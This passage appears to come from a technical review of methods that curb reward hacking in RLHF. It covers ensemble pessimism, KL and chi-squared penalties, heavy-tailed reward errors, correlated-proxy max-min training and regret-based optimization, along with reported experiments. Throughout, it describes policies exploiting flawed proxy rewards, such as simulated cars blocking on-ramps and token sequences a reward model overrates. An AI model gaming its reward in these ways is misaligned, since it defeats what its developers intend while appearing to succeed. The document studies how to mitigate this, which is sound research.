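If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the effective reward equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, which is the variance rule with its multiplier fixed at $1/(2\tau)$. As $\tau$ grows, the adversary stays closer to $p$ and the effective reward approaches the mean. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score.

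Suppose five reward models score one response 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, and all five score a second response 2.4. The first response has a mean score of 2.6 and a sample variance of 0.8. The second has an effective reward of 2.4 whatever the weight on the variance penalty, because the models agree.

| Price τ | Exact effective reward of the first response | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
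| 1 | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −1.40 |

The first response is ahead at $\tau=10$ and behind at the two smaller values of $\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ the variance formula gives a value below every score in the ensemble, which no reweighting of those scores could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as a default for small ensembles, because the exact expression is very sensitive to a single low score. But with five models the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and a small $\tau$ magnifies that error.

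This adversary also picks a reward model separately for each response. Suppose one reward model scores response A 2 and response B 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. Choosing each response half the time has an average reward of 1 under either model, but the minimum rule gives it 0 because it uses the second model's score for A and the first model's score for B. The adversary in Liu and colleagues' method has to pick one reward model for all responses, so it can't combine the lowest scores from different models.

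Hahami and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments with ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but warned that the members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes. When they all overrate a bad response, the variance is small and none of these rules deducts much. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

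### Two prices with opposite effects

Hahami and colleagues set $\tau$ equal to $\beta$, the weight on the policy's KL penalty, which removes one hyperparameter. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal. Setting them separately makes sense because raising $\beta$ makes the policy more cautious, while raising $\tau$ makes the reward less cautious.

Suppose a reference policy gives each of the two responses above half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy almost never gives the disputed response at $\tau=0.1$, but gives it 84% of the time at $\tau=10$. The choice of $\beta$ should depend on how much one trusts the reward away from the reference policy, and the choice of $\tau$ on how much one trusts the ensemble's spread as a measure of its error.

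### When uncertainty raises the reward

A Bayesian derivation of KL-penalized training gives the opposite sign. It imagines that a response with reward $r$ "succeeds" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after a shift that makes the highest reward zero, and asks which response probably produced a success. With an uncertain reward, the chance of success is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over $p$. The effective reward becomes

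$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

or $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution. The disputed response in the example now scores 2.81 at $\beta=1$, above its mean of 2.6. An uncertain response has a better chance of being excellent, and this calculation pays attention to excellent outcomes.

A neutral option is to average the ordinary KL-penalized objective over $p$, which gives exactly the mean reward because expected reward is linear in the reward. The KL penalty on the policy therefore does not determine how to treat uncertainty in the reward, and a designer who wants pessimism has to add it as a separate assumption.

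### Why χ² fits what the data can show

A reward model trained on comparisons should be accurate on average over the responses in those comparisons. If they come from the reference policy, more data reduces the mean squared error $\epsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta^2]$, where $\Delta$ is again the proxy reward minus the true reward. Rewards have an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so we can choose it to make the average error zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

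$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big)\Delta\Big]\le\epsilon\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

An adversary limited only by $\epsilon$ reaches this value by making the reward error proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1$. The worst-case true reward is therefore the proxy reward minus $\epsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The ambiguity set is fixed in advance, and training on comparisons controls the quantity that defines it.

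To get a penalty with a fixed weight, one can use

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}\le\frac\beta2\chi^2+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The last term is an allowance for error that doesn't depend on the policy. In the four-response example, the wrong reward model overrates C by 1 and underrates B by 1, so $\epsilon=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$ the allowance is 0.05. The corresponding term in the general KL bound, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$, is 0.47, almost half the full range of the reward. It is larger because a large error on a rare response dominates the exponential average but hardly affects the mean square.

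Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, builds this penalty into DPO. It replaces $\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability ratio, with $z+\log z$ and clips extreme differences. Using $z+\log z$ corresponds to a penalty of $\beta(\tfrac12\chi^2+\mathrm{KL})$. They keep the KL term because a pure χ² penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and DPO then can't express the reward in terms of the policy.

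The same wrong reward model now does much less damage:

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.255 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.201 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 0.418 |
| χ² and KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.467 |

With a KL penalty, a response's probability can grow by a factor of order $e^{R/\beta}$. The mixed penalty limits the factor to order $1+R/\beta$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. In the table, the KL policy at $\beta=0.1$ also lowers the probability of A, the best response in the data, because it shifts probability to C. Liu and colleagues observed the same decline in DPO.

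With a well-chosen $\beta$, the KL penalty works here, and with 10,000 comparisons the policy would come within 0.01 of always giving A. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which A is only slightly better than the other responses. A $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy away from C on the first prompt keeps it too close to the reference on the second. Across both prompts, the KL policy's shortfall on unlucky datasets shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 halves $1/\log n$ and divides $1/\sqrt n$ by ten.

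### What χPO guarantees

The general theorem measures coverage by $C^\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is 2 for the policy that always gives A and 200 for the policy that always gives B. With a suitable $\beta$, χPO falls short of a comparison policy by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$, so the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The χPO guarantee, unlike the one for RPO, does not require convexity.

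The guarantee requires that the model can represent the ideal policy and that preferences follow the logistic rule. Huang and colleagues prove that without that rule, no algorithm can have this kind of guarantee. The best $\beta$ also depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, which the developer may not know. The bound again grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge:

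| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO are practically tied at their best settings, but χPO tolerates a small $\beta$ and long training much better. Part of this advantage comes from χPO's stronger penalty at the same $\beta$, since it adds a χ² term to the KL term. A fairer comparison would include DPO with values of $\beta$ above 0.05.

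### Heavy-tailed errors defeat the KL penalty

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

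Their construction is simple. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of responses that score above it to $10/t$. These responses alone then contribute at least 10 to the expected proxy reward. What it costs depends on the tail:

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ | KL if the tail is $t^{-3}$ | χ² if the tail is $t^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
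| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence stays near 10 with the exponential tail but falls toward zero with the power-law tail. The 10 can be replaced by any number, so with the power-law tail no value of $\beta$ keeps the penalized objective bounded above.

The true reward barely changes. If it is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can change its mean by at most 0.024. Nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is then error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

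In the robust reading, the cause is that a heavy upper tail makes the exponential moment $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$ infinite for every $\beta$, which puts the error outside the KL penalty's ambiguity set. The derivation of the supervised loss depends on a similar moment, $Z_r$, which is finite because Liu and colleagues assume bounded rewards.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist. It does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove an encouraging counterpart. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero.

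Independence matters a great deal there. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed, but nearly all the responses with extremely high proxy scores are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their average true reward approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues think dependence of this general kind explains why overoptimization occurs even with light-tailed reward models.

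### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the evidence was ambiguous for Starling on random tokens. The chat model's texts are much closer than random tokens to what a reference policy writes, so they consider Starling's scores more likely to be light-tailed on a reference policy's text.

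Sampling can miss very rare responses, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The exploit in the theorem does the opposite, gaining a lot of reward for little KL divergence. However, this result comes from one search method on one model, and the distribution of the scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of the errors.

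A bounded reward removes the problem in the theorem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce other errors. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to limit its largest losses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training runs succeeded without a KL penalty, including one with rule-based rewards. It describes the penalty as a last resort that limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed proxy but does not correct the proxy.

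### Stronger penalties in 2026

The last column of the tail table suggests using χ² instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, which approach KL as the order approaches 1 and equal $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. They prove that bounding a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also bounds the expected proxy reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some $\theta>0$, up to scaling.

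Power laws fall more slowly than that. The χ² penalty still works for the tail $t^{-3}$ because the variance is finite. If the tail is $t^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite, and the χ² divergence of the same construction is about $100/\sqrt t$, which goes to zero. Even when the proxy reward is finite, that doesn't show how much of it is real.

Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test their penalty, they made the tails heavier artificially by raising the absolute value of each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these rewards and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The stronger model's score did not rise steadily with the proxy reward under KL, but the two moved together more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties.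 Because the experiments used $\beta=1$ for every order, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one, as with χPO.

A stronger penalty can also limit the gains from a good reward model. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, study systems that generate several responses and use a reward model to select one. For each prompt, they estimate the shape of the upper end of the scores and use it to choose a penalty between KL and χ². They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded reward, so their results don't test the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation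 under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

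## Robust formulations that lead to a different policy: correlated proxies and worst-case regret

In most of the cases so far, solving for the adversary's best move gave a penalty already in use. Two recent lines of work change the problem, one by starting from a different set of possible true rewards and the other by measuring failure as regret. In both, the exact solution can be a policy that the familiar penalties do not give.

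### Proxies that are right under ordinary behavior

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose a reward by picturing ordinary behavior and picking something that tracks the goal under that behavior. In one of the paper's simulators, a few automated cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy includes average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on the proxy alone makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

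In the correlated-proxies formulation, a proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Optimizing for the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

To state their bound, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the occupancy measure, be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Write $v$ for the policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ for $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the policy visits only states and actions that the reference also visits, then

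$$\text{true reward}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(v-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the part in brackets. A weaker correlation means a larger penalty weight.

### Penalizing visits instead of actions

The KL penalty in RLHF compares the action probabilities of two policies state by state. This comparison can miss a large change in behavior that builds up over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that is slightly more likely to give a little less insulin stays close to the reference in each state, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure captures that drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that nearly all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

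They trained policies in five environments and report the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method:

| Environment | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Root χ² on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
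| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Penalizing visits rather than actions matters most in the glucose and tomato environments. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker, since a KL penalty on visits did nearly as well in the glucose environment and better in the pandemic one. In RLHF, visits and actions coincide because a whole response counts as one action. The difference between the penalties there is smaller than the spread between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between visits and actions to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

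### Solving the max-min problem exactly

The ORPO bound holds for every true reward with correlation $r$, but it is not the worst case, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) computes. The paper's proof uses Lagrange multipliers and a geometric argument, but the geometric argument alone is enough to prove the result.

Let $P$ be the rescaled proxy. Any true reward with correlation $r$ has the form

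$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $P$ under the reference. The adversary chooses $E$. Let $L=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the ratio of visit frequencies. The policy's average of any reward with mean 0 is that reward's average product with $L-1$ under the reference, so its true reward is

$$rv+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(L-1)E].$$

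Now split the shift in visits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder, $L-1=vP+M$, with $M$ uncorrelated with $P$. The mean square of $L-1$ is $\chi^2$, so the mean square of $M$ is $\chi^2-v^2$. Because $E$ is uncorrelated with $P$, the adversary can exploit only $M$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it does best with $E=-M/\sqrt{\chi^2-v^2}$, and the worst-case true reward is

$$rv-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-v^2}.$$

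With $r=0.6$, $v=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, this equals $0.6-0.8\times1=-0.2$. The policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward but may be worse than the reference. The unknown mean and spread of the true reward only shift and rescale the worst case, so they don't affect which policy is best.

Liu and colleagues point out two differences from ORPO. First, the penalty weight after division by $r$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ instead of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r=0.6$, this is 1.33 instead of 0.8. Second, the penalty subtracts $v^2$ from $\chi^2$. A shift that follows the proxy is safe in this setting because the correlation fixes how much true reward the shift brings.

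In the numerical example, the ORPO bound is −0.22, slightly below the exact value of −0.2. The bound and the exact value agree only where both are zero, at $v=\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The two formulas therefore certify the same policies as no worse than the reference, but the policy that ranks best among them can differ between the formulas.

### How the correction changes the policy

Suppose a prompt has three responses, the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3, and the rescaled proxy rewards are $(1.22,\,0,\,-1.22)$. With $r=0.6$, only two true rewards satisfy the conditions. They are $(1.30,\,-1.13,\,-0.17)$, under which the second response is the worst, and $(0.17,\,1.13,\,-1.30)$, under which it is the best.

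| Policy | Proxy value $v$ | $\chi^2$ | ORPO bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67/33/0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 73/27/0 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Always the first | 1.22 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

ORPO's solution is 73/27/0, while the max-min solution is 67/33/0. Under the max-min policy, the visit ratios are $(2,1,0)$, so the shift $(1,0,-1)$ is proportional to the proxy and the penalty is zero. The policy earns 0.49 under either true reward.

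Both policies assign zero probability to the third response. This happens because doubling the shift away from the reference doubles $v$, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2-v^2}$. If a small shift helps, a larger one in the same direction helps more, until some probability reaches zero.

For a single decision, a policy can always shift in proportion to the proxy, which guarantees some improvement. Over many steps, the environment limits which visit frequencies a policy can have, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is then hard to guarantee in general.

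### Max-min training in the same five environments

Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in these environments and compared them with ORPO. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations from the reference's mean reward, at the value of $r$ used in max-min training:

| Environment | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
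| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training improves the worst case in all five environments, often by a very large factor. ORPO scores higher on the true reward in three of them, but Liu and colleagues note that ORPO selects its penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

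A more serious problem is that all of the trained policies score below zero in the worst-case columns. The reference policy has a worst case of exactly zero, so the best max-min policy can't score below that. Either training stopped far from the solution or the estimates of $\chi^2$ are poor, and either way, the trained policies aren't guaranteed to beat the reference.

A variant called Linear Max-Min does better on this point. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights, which leaves the adversary far fewer options. Its worst case is +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic when the adversary is limited to the proxy's features. These values fall to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary can use the true reward's features instead, so the guarantee depends on having listed the right features. Designers can also use the adversary's weights to see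 where the proxy is vulnerable to exploitation. In the pandemic simulator, the largest weight was always on the feature for keeping restrictions at a lower stage.

The results are sensitive to $r$. Liu and colleagues trained with nine values of $r$ in each of four environments, and the max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference in only 13 of the 36 cases. In traffic, it did so only at $r=0.3$ and $r=0.4$. ORPO, with its weights calculated from the same values of $r$, beat the reference in 15 cases.

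Choosing a low $r$ is safe in theory, because the worst case rises with $r$ whenever the policy's proxy value is positive. A developer who can obtain the true reward for a sample of states and actions could estimate the correlation and set $r$ to the lower end of its confidence interval. But training with low values of $r$ often went badly in the experiments, which suggests that this method would not be enough.

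### States that the reference never visits

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward except in one state, which the reference policy visits once in 10,000 steps and where the proxy is 10 standard deviations too high. The correlation is then about 0.995, and the ORPO weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is only about 0.1. But for a policy that spends all its time in that state, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 100, so the penalty is about 10, just enough to cancel the error.

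If the reference never visits the state, this protection disappears. The proxy and the true reward agree everywhere the reference goes, so $r$ is exactly 1 and the weight is zero. The theorem no longer applies, because it requires the policy to visit only states that the reference visits. In the max-min problem, an adversary can set the reward in an unvisited state arbitrarily low, so the worst-case reward of any policy that goes there has no lower bound.

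Liu and colleagues exclude these visits from their worst-case figures and report their share separately. In traffic, the share is zero for the max-min policy and about 0.04% for ORPO, and even that small share is enough to void the guarantee.

Visits to unfamiliar states and actions are hard to detect in large environments. Both methods estimate $L$ with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in traffic stayed near 1.4, the loss of a discriminator that rates every state and action as equally likely under both policies. The penalty would then be close to zero whatever the policy did. Training the discriminator for longer halved ORPO's visits to unfamiliar states and actions. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator detected no such visits for any method, but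 Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them.

### Looking for a usable penalty weight

A penalty on distance from the reference policy can fail even with perfect estimates if the good policy is far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested for this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In each of four grid environments, they trained a safe policy in a version without the flaw, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its observed return $J$ minus $\lambda$ times its distance $D$ from the safe policy, and checked whether any $\lambda>0$ ranks the good policy first.

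The good policy beats the safe one only if $\lambda$ is small enough, and it usually beats the hacking one only if $\lambda$ is large enough:

$$\frac{J_{\mathrm{hack}}-J_{\mathrm{good}}}{D_{\mathrm{hack}}-D_{\mathrm{good}}}<\lambda<\frac{J_{\mathrm{good}}-J_{\mathrm{safe}}}{D_{\mathrm{good}}}.$$

This assumes that the hacking policy is farther from the safe policy than the good policy is. Suppose the observed returns are 10 for the safe policy, 20 for the good one and 50 for the hacking one, and that the good policy is at distance 2 from the safe one. If the hacking policy is at distance 12, any $\lambda$ between 3 and 5 works. If it is at distance 4, no $\lambda$ works, because it would have to be both above 15 and below 5.

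Because χ² and KL need policies with some randomness, they tried two ways of adding it. The table gives the share of ten runs in which a suitable $\lambda$ exists:

| Randomness and distance | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions, root χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
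| 5% random actions, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, a suitable weight exists in 42 of 160 cases, and it may differ from run to run. No suitable weight exists in any of the cases from the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where a switch makes the observed reward for pushing rocks ten times that for diamonds.

The test compares only three policies, and a fourth might have the highest penalized score and still do reasonably well, as happened when Laidlaw and colleagues trained in a similar tomato grid with a different reference. The test also leaves out the max-min objective. But it shows that when the hacking policy gains a lot of proxy reward per unit of distance and the good policy gains little, a penalty on distance favors the hacking policy no matter how it is tuned. Opryshko and colleagues propose screening each new experience instead, and rejecting those that would lead to a policy the agent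 currently values less.

### Worst-case regret

The adversaries so far minimize the policy's reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that this is the wrong objective, because if an altered reward is bad for every policy, choosing a different policy would not have helped. The paper's method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), measures how much worse the policy does than the best policy under the *same* altered reward.

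In the first two-response example, the learned rewards were $(1.0,\,0.8)$ and a Euclidean adversary led to a 65/35 policy. Here the learned rewards are the same, but the absolute changes to them may sum to at most $\delta=0.5$.

An adversary that minimizes value uses its whole budget on the most likely response, so the worst-case value is $\pi\cdot\hat r-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. If the first response has probability $q\ge0.5$, this equals $0.8+0.2q-0.5q$, which is highest at $q=0.5$. Maximizing worst-case value therefore gives an even split. The same holds for any gap between the rewards smaller than 0.5, so the policy does not depend on which response the proxy ranks first.

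For regret, the adversary can make either response the better choice. If it raises the first reward to 1.5, the best policy always gives the first response, and the regret is $0.7(1-q)$. If it raises the second reward to 1.3, the regret is $0.3q$. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q=0.7$:

| Policy | Worst-case value | Regret if the first reward rises | Regret if the second rises | Worst regret |
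|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Even split | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 70/30 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The even split, which is best for worst-case value, has the highest worst-case regret of the three.

The general formula takes one more step. For a rival response $i$ and changes $\Delta$, the regret is $\hat r_i-\pi\cdot\hat r$ plus $\Delta_i-\pi\cdot\Delta$. The adversary gains most by putting the whole budget on $\Delta_i$, which adds $\delta(1-\pi_i)$. Choosing the worst rival gives

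$$\text{worst regret}=\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\pi\cdot\hat r.$$

### The water-filling rule

We call $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ the level of response $i$. The highest level determines the worst rival, and a policy can lower a response's level by giving that response more probability.

Suppose there are three responses with rewards $(1.00,\,0.75,\,0.70)$ and $\delta$ is still 0.5. If the policy always gives the first response, the levels are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.70. Moving one percentage point of probability from the first response to the second lowers the second's level by 0.005 and expected reward by only 0.0025. This remains worthwhile until the second response has 10% probability and its level is 0.70, the same as the third's.

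Lowering the highest level any further requires giving probability to both. Giving one percentage point to each would again lower the level by 0.005, but the loss would be larger, at $0.0025+0.0030=0.0055$. The best policy is therefore 90/10/0.

The general rule sets a threshold $t$. Each response except the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its reward is above $t$ and zero otherwise, and the top response gets the rest. The threshold falls until either the top response's level reaches it or lowering it further would lose more than it gains. The second limit applies when the hedged responses' reward gaps from the top response add up to more than $\delta$. In the two-response example, $t=0.65$, and the second response gets $0.15/0.5=30\%$.

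The policy always gives the top response when the budget is very small and approaches a uniform distribution when the budget is very large. A uniform distribution suits language models poorly, which is equally a problem with an entropy bonus.

### From regret to a reward bonus

A language model can't set the probability of each response separately, so the paper turns the rule into a change to the training reward. Minimizing worst-case regret is the same as maximizing $\pi\cdot\hat r-\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)$. Raising the probability of the response with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ reduces the subtracted term at rate $\delta$, which has the same effect on the gradient as adding $\delta$ to that response's reward.

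In the two-response example, an even split has levels 0.75 and 0.55. The bonus goes to the first response, and training shifts the policy toward it. At a 90/10 split, the levels are 0.55 and 0.75. The second response's reward becomes 1.3, and training shifts the policy back.

The model may not have sampled the highest-level response, so a softer version divides the bonus among responses in proportion to $e^{(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau}$ and estimates the shares from the sample. This fits easily into group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses per prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average.

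The bonus favors responses with a high proxy reward and a low probability under the current policy. A KL or χ² penalty often discourages these same responses because they are rare under the reference policy. If the proxy badly overrates a rare response, the bonus makes the model learn it faster.

### What the language-model experiment found

The experiment trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on a learned proxy reward and evaluated it with a separate, larger reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. Each score below is an improvement over the initial model at the point in training where the held-out reward peaked, averaged over five runs:

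| Method | Peak held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, whole bonus to one sampled response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Standard DRO (worst-case value) | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

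DRRO reached a higher peak than GRPO with a lower proxy reward, as we would expect from less reward hacking. Standard DRO had the same budget information but did much worse, as the even split in the small example would suggest. However, the simpler DRRO bonus did not beat GRPO or PPO, so the gain depends on the soft bonus and on a budget that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. These settings were tuned with a stronger reward model, and the peak can only be located with the held-out reward model.

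The theory probably does not explain the gain. A complete response from a language model has a tiny probability, so $\delta\pi_i$ would be negligible at any ordinary budget. The algorithm therefore normalizes probabilities within each sampled group and uses a default budget of 2.5 per sampled response. By the paper's conversion, this corresponds to a $\delta$ of 2.5 times the number of *possible* responses. If the lowest possible reward is within 2.5 of the average, the exact solution at that budget is nearly uniform over all strings, and a response one point better than average is only 1.4 times as likely as an average one.

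The trained model is nothing like that. DRRO's code gives a larger bonus to the less likely of two equally good responses in a group, which resembles an entropy bonus restricted to text the model already writes. Comparing DRRO with GRPO plus an entropy bonus or a KL penalty would test this explanation, but the experiment doesn't include either comparison.

The paper also proves that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, DRRO achieves at least as much true reward as standard DRO. With a correct ranking, though, always giving the top response is best, so no hedging is needed. The theorem therefore shows that DRRO hedges less than DRO, but it is only weak evidence of how well DRRO performs when the proxy ranks responses wrongly.

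### Are these still regularizers?

In a loose sense, yes. For any fixed set of possible true rewards,

$$\min_R\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\max_R\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-R].$$

The last term is a maximum of linear functions of the visit frequencies, so it is convex and can be called a penalty. Liu and colleagues describe their objective both as an equivalent regularized problem and as lying beyond earlier results that connect robustness with regularization, and both descriptions are fair. Their penalty contains the proxy value $v$, so it does not measure distance between two policies and lies outside the family of divergences that includes KL and χ². They note that χPO cannot use it for that reason.

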